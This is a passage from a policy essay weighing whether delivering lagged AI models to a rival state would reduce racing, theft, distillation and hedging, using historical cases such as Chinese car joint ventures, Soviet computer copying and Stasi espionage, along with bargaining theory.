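Even a satisfied recipient might need a research programme to use what it receives. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave that name to a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, much of which it learns by doing its own research. Free outside knowledge can therefore lead a firm to do more research, so that it can understand and benefit from discoveries made elsewhere. They also warned that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to recognise important developments and may never get back in.

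Running a delivered model takes much less expertise than using a scientific paper, because the weights work whether or not the recipient understands them. Adapting the model to local needs, checking it for hidden faults and making it run on different chips are harder, and most people who can do those things can also train models. A leader that wanted its rival to benefit from the deliveries would therefore have to accept the rival keeping staff who could resume the race.

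Using a large data set on China's large and medium-sized enterprises, Hu, Jefferson and Qian (2005) found in *R&D and Technology Transfer* that purchased technology and a firm's own research complemented each other in raising productivity. The more research a firm did itself, the more it gained from the technology it bought, whether that technology came from China or abroad. Foreign investment, however, did not help firms use the foreign technology they bought.

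In 2018, Kun Jiang and co-authors found a similar pattern among Chinese firms in the same industry as a joint venture, a company owned jointly by a foreign and a Chinese firm. On balance, the joint ventures benefited these firms, perhaps twice as much as wholly foreign-owned companies did, and the firms that did the most research gained the most.

Neither finding shows that receiving technology caused more research. Well-managed firms may buy more technology, do more research and use both better. But if received technology and a state's own research are complements in AI as well, a state that cut its research after the first delivery would get less from the second, which would give it a reason not to make the cut.

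### Chinese carmakers and their foreign partners

The Chinese car industry had regular access to foreign technology for decades, and researchers have measured both effects there. To produce and sell cars in China, foreign carmakers had to form joint ventures with state-owned Chinese companies. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2024) traces the policy to 1983, when American Motors set up the first such venture in Beijing. The early ventures mostly assembled kits of imported parts to avoid a tariff of around 250%, and their Chinese partners gained little technology. In 1994 the government banned the kits, required research centres and local parts, and capped foreign ownership at 50%.

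A state-owned carmaker that received half the profits from a popular Volkswagen or Toyota had a strong reason not to develop a competing car. Howell (2018), in *Joint ventures and technology adoption*, tested whether this disincentive, called the replacement effect, outweighed the benefit of learning from the partner. She studied how carmakers responded to new fuel economy standards, which forced them either to adopt better technology or to make worse cars. Companies with joint ventures lowered the quality and price of their cars relative to companies without them. She concluded that the partnerships had discouraged innovation.

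Bai and colleagues found that Chinese companies also learned from the partnerships. They used J.D. Power ratings, based on malfunctions and drivers' experiences, for nearly all car models produced in China from 2001 to 2014. If a Chinese company learned from its partner, its own cars should have the same strengths as its partner's. For example, Brilliance, BMW's partner, should make cars with unusually good engines, and FAW, Toyota's partner, should make unusually fuel-efficient ones.

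When a joint-venture model scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect of quality, the Chinese partner's own models in the same class scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese companies' models did. The similarity grew over time, and it also appeared among ventures formed in the 1980s and 1990s, when most Chinese companies knew too little about cars to choose partners for particular strengths. Almost none of the knowledge spread through patents. Much of it seems to have spread through workers who changed employers and through suppliers that served both companies.

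The partnerships' overall contribution was modest. Malfunction rates of Chinese models fell by more than 75% over the period, and the partnerships accounted for 8.3% of the improvement in the partners' own cars. That figure excludes anything the whole industry learned from the presence of foreign companies. Duarte, who summarised the study for Harvard Kennedy School, took this as a reason to doubt that forced partnerships are essential to long-term competitiveness.

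The two studies can both be right, even though they appear to conflict. Bai and colleagues' main comparison adjusts for each car's overall quality to isolate what the car is relatively good at. If a company learned about engines from BMW but put less effort into its own cars as a whole, this comparison would detect the learning but miss the lost effort, which Howell tests for directly. Together, the studies suggest that foreign technology made Chinese partners more capable but less ambitious.

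Dustmann and Zhang (2025) found a similar split among carmakers in *Directed Technical Change Under Regulation*, which studied a Chinese policy that gives carmakers credits for fuel economy and for electric vehicles. Established companies, which had petrol cars to protect, were discouraged from offering high-quality electric ones, while newcomers offered better ones. The replacement effect therefore applies only to whoever earns money from the old product. If a trailing state gave the delivered AI models to its leading laboratory to sell, that laboratory might lose interest in building its own, but a start-up with no share of the income would still have an incentive to try.

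Car technology also changes much more slowly than AI, and the joint ventures delivered factories, managers and training along with designs. Most of the learning in the car industry seems to have happened through daily contact, which model weights don't provide. A delivered model could support the rival's own research only as a tool for its researchers, and car designers could not use a car that way.

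### The Soviet copy of the IBM 360

In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union chose to follow an older American design at the expense of some of its own. It had capable computer designers. The BESM-6, which Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow completed in 1967, could carry out about a million operations a second. But Soviet factories made several families of computers that could not run one another's programs, and software was scarce. IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, was a range of machines of different sizes that ran the same software. By the end of the decade, the Soviet government had decided to join its East European allies in building a common series compatible with the 360. Lebedev opposed the decision.

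IBM did not share anything, so Soviet-bloc engineers had to reproduce the machines from documentation, software and whatever equipment they could get, using components from their own factories. The first computers in the Ryad series appeared in the early 1970s. IBM had announced the 360's successor, the System/370, in 1970. The engineers followed that too, with a second generation of Ryad machines later in the decade, and they also copied American minicomputers.

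Access to a large body of American software was a real gain, and the Ryad machines became the standard computers of Soviet civilian institutions. But the decision to copy also took engineers and money away from independent designs, and some Soviet designers later blamed it for the decline of their field. Copying replaced much of the independent design work without saving the state its research budget, because copying a complicated machine is itself a large research project. A programme that follows another country's machines also can't easily overtake them.

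The Soviet government accepted this position in offices and factories, where it followed IBM, but it paid for its own designs where it thought its security depended on them. Lebedev's institute, for example, went on to develop the Elbrus computers, which the military used for missile defence.

It's hard to know how much copying held Soviet computing back. Soviet factories struggled to make reliable components, and the planning system gave them little reason to improve, so an independent series might have fallen behind as well. The comparison with lagged sharing is also loose, because the Soviet Union took a design without permission and had no promise of the next one. A recipient of model weights could run them at once, so engineers who would have spent years reproducing an American machine could instead adapt the model, as the satisfaction view predicts, or work on its successor.

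### Do results about companies apply to states?

Most of this evidence concerns businesses, which give up research when it stops being profitable. A government can decide to fund research anyway, and it has reason to value independence if it fears that deliveries will stop or that a foreign model contains hidden instructions. In the example above, a delivered model worth 65 made a programme costing 25 unprofitable. If the government values that model at only 54 because a rival supplies it, the gain from building its own rises to 26. This exceeds the programme's cost, so racing is worthwhile again, even if the delivered model doesn't help with the research.

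The Chinese government acted on that preference in carmaking. Before 2000, most of the Chinese joint-venture partners relied on their foreign partners' car models and had few brands of their own, Bai and colleagues report. Although the companies had a comfortable income from foreign technology, in 2004 the government announced that it wanted Chinese brands and offered tax incentives for research. The companies then began to launch their own brands, including Roewe, which Volkswagen's partner SAIC introduced in 2006. This seriously weakens the case for reading Howell's result as support for lagged sharing, since the same government would be receiving the AI models.

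Li and Lazonick describe learning from foreign technology as a general strategy in a study of Chinese computers, cars, communications technology and semiconductors. In their account, Chinese companies learned from abroad through joint ventures, international supply chains and people who returned from jobs in foreign industry. They define indigenous innovation as improvement in a country's productive capabilities that builds on such learning and lets its companies compete globally. On that definition, learning from foreign technology is an early stage of a country's own research. A state that follows this strategy would use a delivered model as a starting point for its own research.

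Recent work on American companies found that the recipients of their technology did become stronger competitors. Choi, Cui and colleagues (2025) studied joint ventures between multinational companies and Chinese firms. *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China*, a summary of their results, reports that the Chinese partners grew faster than other firms and that their patents became more like those of their foreign partners. In industries that received more foreign investment, Chinese firms with no joint venture also grew faster and became more technologically advanced, while American firms did worse in both size and innovation.

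Other differences between industries could explain part of that pattern. To estimate the overall effect, Choi and colleagues built a model of the two economies in which firms choose whether to form joint ventures and how much to innovate. They calculated that a ban on joint ventures from 1999 would have raised American welfare by 1.2% and increased American innovation. The ventures benefited large American firms but hurt smaller ones and lowered workers' wages. This makes Gallini's kind of licensing harder to apply to countries. Her licensor bears the cost if the licensee becomes too strong, so it has every reason to be careful, while the multinationals took the profit from entering China and left much of the cost to other Americans.

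China lifted its cap on foreign ownership of carmakers in 2022, and foreign carmakers now use their Chinese joint ventures as a source of technology. Caixin's *Foreign Carmakers Turn China Joint Ventures Into Export Bases* (2026) reports that they increasingly export vehicles those ventures developed, and describes this as a reversal of decades of one-way technology transfer into China. The reversal came about forty years after the first joint venture. For much of that time, the Chinese partners would have seemed satisfied with second place to the foreign carmakers working with them.

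## What would stealing the current frontier model still add?

A trailing state that accepts older models and cuts its own research can still try to steal the current frontier model. It gains from trying if the residual value of theft, meaning how much more the frontier model is worth to it than the best model it already has, outweighs the expense and effort of stealing and the risks of failure and exposure.

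In the earlier example, the state's own model is worth 40, the delivered older model 65 and the frontier model 80. Suppose stealing the frontier model costs 20, including all risks.

| Value of the frontier model | Best model the state holds | Gain from theft | Net gain after a cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Its own (40) | 40 | 20 |
| 80 | Delivered (65) | 15 | −5 |
| 280 | Its own (40) | 240 | 220 |
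| 280 | Delivered (65) | 215 | 195 |

Lagged sharing stops the theft of the model worth 80. In the last two rows, the frontier model also gives its holder a decisive military or cyber advantage worth a further 200, which the older model doesn't provide. The delivery again reduces the gain from theft by only 25, the amount it adds to what the state already holds, so theft remains very profitable. With the cost at 20, the delivery changes the state's decision only if the frontier model is worth between 60 and 85. If the model is worth less, the state wouldn't have stolen it anyway, and if it is worth more, the state still will.

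The length of the lag also matters. To prevent the theft of a model worth 80, the leader has to deliver one worth more than 60. If the leader insisted on a three-generation lag and the delivered model were worth only 50, stealing the frontier model would still bring a net gain of 10. A cautious leader would prefer to share only very old models, but those do the least to reduce theft.

Under a conditional guarantee, the threat of losing later deliveries would help deter theft of the model worth 80 but probably not of the one worth 280. If the leader had an even chance of detecting the theft, the state would have to lose about 390 when caught to offset a net gain of 195. At 25 per delivery, that is sixteen deliveries, which would take more than ten years if one arrived every eight months. A government that expected the stolen model to settle the rivalry would care little about deliveries that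 far ahead.

For ordinary uses, a stolen model also loses its value quickly once sharing begins. Under the one-generation lag in the first section's timetable, the leader finishes Model 2 in September 2027 and hands it over in May 2028. A state that steals it in October gets it seven months early, and one that steals it in April gets it one month early. But a state might need only a few weeks of use to gain a decisive advantage.

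### What an older copy leaves out

The advantage worth 200 is invented, but Andrew Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, thinks a similar one is emerging. In April 2026 he testified to a commission that advises the US Congress on China. In that testimony, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), he said China had only limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but they are growing because the leading models are starting to give a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity.

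This kind of advantage fades with time. A model that finds software flaws is most useful to an attacker before defenders have used the same model to find and repair them. By the time the leader delivers the model, it has had a whole generation to make repairs. Many computers get repairs late, so the delivered model would still have some value to an attacker, though much less than before. Lohn points out that AI companies also hold records of thousands of unrepaired flaws, which makes the companies tempting targets even for a state with no interest in their models.

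A rival also learns little from an older model about what the leader can do now. When Lohn testified, Anthropic had not made its new model, Mythos, generally available, and he argued that stealing it was the only way for China to find out what it could do. The leader could reveal some of this by letting its rival test the current model through an API, but the rival would struggle to tell whether it was testing the leader's best model or a deliberately weakened one.

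Lagged sharing would give the rival a new reason to spy, because it would want to check that the leader was not finishing models in secret to delay deliveries. A spy who only confirms that a new model exists does much less harm than one who copies it. But the leader cannot easily tell the two apart, and good security keeps both out.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a similar difficulty in a world where states threaten sabotage to hold back one another's AI projects. In that world, security must be strong enough to keep models away from non-state groups, but weak enough for governments to see each other's progress. A lag treaty would face the same problem unless it included agreed inspections.

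Finally, the trailing state might want the leader's latest training methods, which don't come with the weights and would help it build a better model than the leader's. Lohn lists algorithms and practical knowledge of how to train models among China's possible targets. He also warns that companies are writing down more of their employees' know-how so that AI systems can use it, which makes it easier to steal. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for allegedly stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

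### What stolen weights are worth without chips

A thief who copies a model's weights gets none of the chips needed to run it. If the trailing state has a quarter of the leader's chips, it can run about a quarter as many copies of the stolen model. Training a successor from the stolen weights would also be slower, since a run that takes the leader three months would take the trailing state about a year. By then the leader would probably have a newer model.

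The state's chips also cannot run the stolen model and the delivered one at the same time. Suppose the stolen model needs twice as much computing per task, so the state can complete 1,000 tasks an hour with the delivered model but only 500 with the stolen one. For routine work in hospitals and offices, where the delivered model is good enough, switching would halve the output for little benefit. The state would use the stolen model only for its hardest problems. A shortage of chips therefore reduces the ordinary gain of 15 in the example, perhaps to almost nothing.

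A chip shortage offers less protection against the gain of 200. Running a model for a whole economy takes vast numbers of chips, but finding one serious flaw in an enemy's air defences might take very few. If the most dangerous uses need little computing, a chip shortage will deter theft mainly where lagged sharing would already have deterred it.

### East Germany's industrial spies

East Germany is the best-documented case of what stolen technology does for a country that is behind. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) studied a database from the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. It lists 189,725 pieces of information that the Stasi received from informants abroad between 1970 and 1989, with keywords describing each one. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match the information to 16 industrial sectors. They then tested whether the sectors that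 received more of it caught up faster with their West German counterparts in productivity, meaning how much they produced from a given amount of labour and equipment.

The sectors that received more secrets did catch up faster. An increase of one standard deviation in the flow of secrets, relative to a sector's output, narrowed the productivity gap with West Germany by 6.9 percentage points over the following three years. Spies might have concentrated on sectors that were about to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only changes in the flow that the Stasi was unlikely to have planned, such as those that occurred when informants stopped reporting, and the estimated effect grew. They also checked 18 other developed countries that did not receive the secrets and found no comparable effect on their productivity relative to West Germany's.

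The published version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), estimates that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The 2017 draft estimated the equivalent loss at about 6%, so the direction of the draft's detailed results is more reliable than their exact size.

Most of the benefit of the Stasi's spying came from a few excellent pieces of information. The Stasi graded part of what it received and rated only 2.8% of those items "very valuable", but these had by far the largest effect on productivity. This makes stealing AI models look more worthwhile, since a frontier model's weights would be a single, extraordinarily valuable item.

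However, in a fast-moving field like electronics and computing, East Germany needed a constant supply of stolen secrets just to fall behind more slowly. That sector received by far the most stolen information, yet West German productivity in it went from 376% above East Germany's in 1972 to 416% above it in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson calculate that the gap would have reached 562% without the spying.

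### Does getting closer make theft pay better?

The secrets helped most in sectors where East Germany was already close to West Germany. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by the initial productivity gap. The effect in the closest group was about three times as large as in the second and six times as large as in the third, and they found no clear effect in the most distant group. Their explanation is that engineers who were nearly level could make better use of what they received.

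This suggests that lagged sharing could raise the return to theft by bringing the recipient closer to the frontier. In the worked example, sharing lowers the return because the state steals weights, and the better its existing model, the less a stolen one improves on it. Stolen training methods, however, could be worth more to a state with a better model. Suppose a state could use stolen methods to add 10 to its own model, worth 40, or 30 to a delivered model worth 65. The delivery would then triple the value of stealing the methods, while cutting the value of stealing the weights from 40 to 15.

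Whether this would happen depends on why closeness helped in East Germany. If its strong sectors benefited because they had skilled engineers, delivered weights alone would not give another country the same ability. China already has such engineers, so the danger is more serious there than in a country that depended completely on deliveries.

Legal access to foreign goods didn't make stolen secrets less useful to East Germany. Glitz and Meyersson found that espionage had similar effects in sectors where imports were scarce and sectors where they were relatively plentiful, though they had expected it to matter most where imports were scarce. They suggest that imported goods and stolen know-how may have complemented each other. The comparison with lagged sharing is loose, because Western embargoes restricted trade in advanced technology and nobody promised East Germany a regular supply. Still,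 the finding is evidence against assuming that a state will stop stealing once it can get part of what it wants legally.

In other cases, theft seems to have helped the thief less. The Soviet Union had trouble exploiting the technology it stole, which often led to technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017). *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, a draft by Kao and Tadepalli (2026), is based on 164 cases of espionage against American companies. They found that the victims' revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years, with no such fall at companies whose attackers obtained nothing. China was the beneficiary in 80% of the cases, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that its exports gained market share as a result.

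Their results suggest that theft can damage the victim even when the thief gains little. A state that cares mainly about the size of the gap would see some value in that damage, and it could not get the same effect from being given older models. AI may be an exception, since the losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research. The results on exports are also less certain than those on companies, because Chinese exports rose even in industries where the spying had failed.

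### Copying by developers who are only months behind

China's leading AI developers already have good second-best models. Lohn put them about half a year behind the American leaders. American companies and officials say these developers still copied American models on a huge scale. If they did, it suggests that having a nearly current model isn't enough to remove the desire for the newest one.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this is accurate,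 MiniMax valued the new model's improvement over its predecessor enough to change its plans within a day.

Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, but it did not publish the records behind its conclusions. It also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with these companies and supports restricting chip exports to China.

In April, a White House memorandum made similar accusations, describing "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns based mainly in China. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process,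 since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. CyberScoop reports that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Anonymous sources later claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but no public technical evidence supports this, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The same sources said the companies had turned to OpenAI after Anthropic tightened its defences.

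China's embassy in the United States called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, IBTimes UK reports. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the accusations to American unease about China's progress, particularly its open-source models. China has also warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026), *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

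Some distillation is beyond dispute because Chinese researchers described it in their own publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages.

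These papers do not establish that anyone used fraudulent accounts. The researchers did not always need the latest model. For a February 2026 paper, they used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, to produce examples of how to coordinate several AI programs. An older model supplied under a lag treaty could have produced such examples, which would have made some copying unnecessary but helped the researchers just as much.

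Sources also disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, data and model design. Axios reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who wrote the April memorandum, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last.

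None of these accusations concerns the theft of model weights. Lohn said it was unclear whether American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibited distillation. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments, according to The Straits Times.

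Distillation is also much cheaper and less risky than stealing weights, so a state that stopped stealing weights might continue distilling. In the worked example, suppose distilling from the frontier model costs 3 and raises the delivered model's value from 65 to 72. The state would then gain a net 4 from distilling but lose a net 5 from stealing the weights. A leader that wanted a lag treaty to end distillation would have to prohibit it explicitly and find a way to detect it.

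Competition between companies could also keep distillation going. Chinese developers that earned nothing from the delivered model would still want something better to sell, and copying the newest American model would be a quick way to get it.

The 2026 cases are therefore good evidence that having a nearly current model does not by itself end demand for the newest one. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a guarantee, because nobody had promised these companies a later model or threatened to withhold one, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

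The Chinese government's own interest in American models may be more limited. In Lohn's view, American companies race to build the most capable AI whatever the cost, while China tries to spread cheap models that are good enough for most purposes. China blocks American AI services and, he suggests, may fear depending on technology that a foreign power could cut off. He calls its incentives to steal "mixed". If he is right, Beijing already has fairly little to gain from theft for ordinary uses, and lagged sharing would reduce that gain further. But sharing would barely affect the demand for cyber advantages, which he believes is growing.

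In 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their countries would not conduct cyberespionage for commercial gain. Lohn remembers optimism at the time that China might stop, but he hears less of it today. The agreement offered China no technology in return, so a lag treaty would at least give Beijing more reason to comply.

### Could better security encourage racing?

Some writers on AI governance argue that protecting model weights better could make a race more intense. If a rival can easily steal the winning model, winning is worth less because the advantage won't last, and losing is less frightening because the loser will soon have the same model. Suppose that when the winner keeps the model to itself, winning is worth 100 and losing is worth −100, a difference of 200. If the loser steals the model halfway through the period in which it matters, the difference falls to about 100, and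 both states have less reason to spend heavily on winning.

In East Germany, sectors that received more stolen information later produced fewer patents, which suggests that theft replaced some domestic research. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, East Germany would have done more research of its own, which would have made up roughly a quarter of the lost productivity. A leader that improved only its security might therefore face less theft and more racing.

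But theft can also intensify a race. A stolen model that speeds up AI research lets the rival close the remaining gap, and the leader may rush to stay ahead. With secure weights, the leader would have a longer lead and could use some of it to test its models or negotiate. Theft also does less to reassure the rival if it lacks the chips to use what it steals, or if the leader can secure a permanent advantage before the theft. The argument for weak security is strongest when holding the same weights makes two states roughly equal, which does not seem to be the case while one has far more computing power.

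A legal guarantee would have part of the same effect, since it also makes losing less damaging. Unlike weak security, it lets the leader control what it hands over and when, and keep its weights away from criminals and other states. The leader also knows what its rival has received, whereas after a suspected theft it may have to assume that the rival took everything it could have.

However, the guarantee would work only if the leader's security were good. In the example, a state that relies on theft gets a model worth 80 at a cost of 20, for a net gain of 60. A state that keeps a promise not to steal gets the delivered model, worth 65, so it does slightly better. If theft cost only 10, the state would do better by stealing, so the leader has to raise the cost above 15 to make the offer worth accepting. For the model worth 280, the cost would have to exceed 215.

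The guarantee also reassures the trailing state less than easy theft would, because the model arrives late. If the winner needs six months to turn a breakthrough into a permanent advantage, a promise to share after twelve months doesn't make losing less frightening. The leader can also cancel deliveries whenever it likes, whereas theft doesn't depend on its consent. A government with good spies inside American AI companies would therefore be unwise to withdraw them after one on-time delivery.

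## Would the trailing state trust the guarantee enough to stop hedging?

The trailing state would probably keep some research of its own as a hedge, because nobody could force the leader to go on delivering models. The guarantee would also be least reliable once the leader had gained a decisive advantage, which is when the trailing state would need it most.

This is the commitment problem, which *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses to explain why states sometimes fight when both would prefer a settlement. Suppose one state is about to become much stronger than its rival. It would like to promise the rival good treatment later, so that the rival doesn't attack now. But once it is stronger it can demand more, and no higher authority will stop it. The rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight while it still can.

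Neither state has to lie or want conquest for this to happen. In Fearon's model, each knows the other's strength and motives, and the motives never change. The weakening state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing.

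A state that relied on lagged sharing would be in a similar position. Suppose the leader's newest model let it disable its rival's military networks. The leader could then stop sharing and dictate terms on trade or territory without fighting. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the trailing state punishes a broken promise by returning to the race, but that threat is empty if it can no longer catch up. Fearon compares such situations to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't make them safe, because a dead man can't retaliate. For a state, the equivalent of being killed is being permanently subordinated by a rival whose lead in power it can never close.

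A lag of even a few months could leave the trailing state far behind if AI improved very fast. If the leader's capability, on some agreed scale, doubled every year, an eight-month-old model would have about 63% of the newest model's capability. If it doubled every month, the older model would have less than 0.5%. Progress might speed up this much if AI took over most AI research. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that states behind might then find it practically impossible to catch up while the growth continued, and that the resulting technology could undermine even their nuclear deterrents.

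### What if the advantage builds slowly?

A close follower has less to fear if the leader needs years to turn better AI into greater power. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) found that bargaining breaks down when power shifts quickly and by a large amount. When it shifts slowly, the strengthening state can make concessions along the way that are worth more to its rival than fighting.

This example, with invented numbers, follows Fearon's model but uses Powell's assumption that fighting destroys part of what the states are fighting over. Two states divide benefits worth 1 a year, and each values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's. Fighting permanently destroys 20% of the benefits, and the winner takes the rest. The trailing state has a 50% chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 4 to it.

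| Fall in the trailing state's chance of winning | Value of fighting now | Most the leader can credibly offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 10% in one year | 4.00 | 1.72 | Fight |
| From 50% to 10% over ten years | 4.00 | 4.31 | Settlement |
| From 50% to 42% in one year | 4.00 | 4.02 | Settlement |

In the first row, the leader can give its rival everything this year, but from next year it will give only enough to keep a much weaker opponent from fighting. In the second row, the rival remains strong enough to insist on a good share for several years. The leader can keep the peace by giving the rival about 69% of the benefits in the first year and 40% in the tenth.

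After that, the trailing state gets only 8%. Slow change avoids a war in this example, but the trailing state still ends up subordinate unless it uses the ten years to stop the decline. A government that expected a slow change would therefore have time to respond and a reason to keep the means to do so.

Lagged sharing could limit the decline, as in the third row. Fearon notes that a rising state may have an incentive to give away some sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked. European powers that gained territory once did something similar by letting their rivals make compensating gains. If delivered models kept the trailing state's chance of winning at 42% or higher, the leader could offer acceptable terms even after a sudden breakthrough. But the older models would have to be good enough to do that, and the leader's decisive model might make them useless.

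How quickly AI would change the balance of power depends partly on whether the advantage requires new physical equipment. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state might need to build large numbers of drones or other weapons before better AI helped its armed forces. Rivals could see that buildup. But Aarne and Petrie also think AI might improve strategy, cyberattacks or persuasion without new equipment, in which case rivals could have very little warning.

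### Hedging as insurance

A trailing state can treat its research programme as insurance against a cut-off in deliveries. Suppose a full programme costs 25 a year, and a cut-off would cost the state 500 if it had no programme but nothing if it did. The full programme is worth funding if the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds 5%. If a reduced programme costing 5 a year prevented the same loss, it would be worth funding if that chance exceeded 1%.

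| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Expected yearly loss without a programme | Does a full programme pay? | Does a reduced programme pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5 | No | No |
| 2% | 10 | No | Yes |
| 6% | 30 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the state would still choose the reduced programme because it gives the same protection at a lower cost. A smaller programme will usually protect it less well, however. If the reduced programme prevented only 300 of the loss, it would be worth its cost if the chance of a cut-off exceeded about 1.7%, and the full programme would be worth the extra 20 only if that chance exceeded 10%. A believable guarantee could therefore lead a rival to shrink its programme considerably without closing it.

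Closing it would take a lot of trust. A 1% chance of a cut-off each year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade, during which the leading state might have three different governments. For comparison, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a much more ambitious agreement between the United States and China, called Plan A. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the project puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%, or a little over 6% a year if spread evenly. Plan A is a different bargain, and an impaired agreement need not mean a complete cut-off, but at that level of risk even the full programme would be better than none.

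The calculation also assumes that the programme would work when the state needed it. A small team might be able to replace deliveries that a new American president had cancelled for political reasons, but it would help much less if the leading state had stopped deliveries because its latest model gave it a decisive advantage. To insure against that, the trailing state would need a programme near the frontier, which would be hard to distinguish from racing. A state that mainly feared permanent subordination would therefore cut its programme much less than one that mainly feared an unreliable supplier.

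A trailing state that relied on API access would lose more in a cut-off than one that held the weights, because it would lose past models as well as future ones. Aarne and Petrie discuss a possible compromise using flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. These are secure processors, attached to AI chips, that can prove what the chips have done or enforce rules on them. The trailing state could run a shared model privately on its own chips, and the leader couldn't take it back, but the state couldn't extract the weights or remove the safeguards. Sharing models this way would be safer for both sides, but it wouldn't guarantee that the leader would deliver the next one.

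### What would Beijing make of an American promise?

Foreign governments saw a recent example of a sudden cut-off in June 2026. On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had to disable both models for all its customers to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

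The government's letter did not specify its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and concluded that the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The department ended the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026).

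The comparison with a lag treaty is imperfect because the government had not promised anyone access to these models, Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and the suspension lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic's other models, which are closer to what lagged sharing would provide, remained available throughout. Still, the order applied to citizens of American allies as well as rivals. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington would cancel a delivery just as quickly over a new security concern, and might not explain the decision in enough detail for Beijing to contest it.

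Chinese officials were suspicious of American proposals well before this. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that they see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". The newspaper reports that at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing regarded as another attempt to hold China back. Sullivan was describing his former negotiating opponents, so his remark is weaker evidence than a statement from Beijing. The delegation's behaviour at the talks is consistent with it, however.

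The United States and China agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. A lag treaty would need much more trust, because China would have to depend on American deliveries and accept a limit on how good its models could be. The 2024 agreement required neither.

Distrust also affects the American side. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, said American diplomats should approach the subject with clear-eyed expectations. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind. An American official who believed this would suspect that China had accepted lagged sharing only to get help catching up, and would grow more suspicious if China then kept a large research programme as insurance.

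### Why the leader might want its rival to hedge

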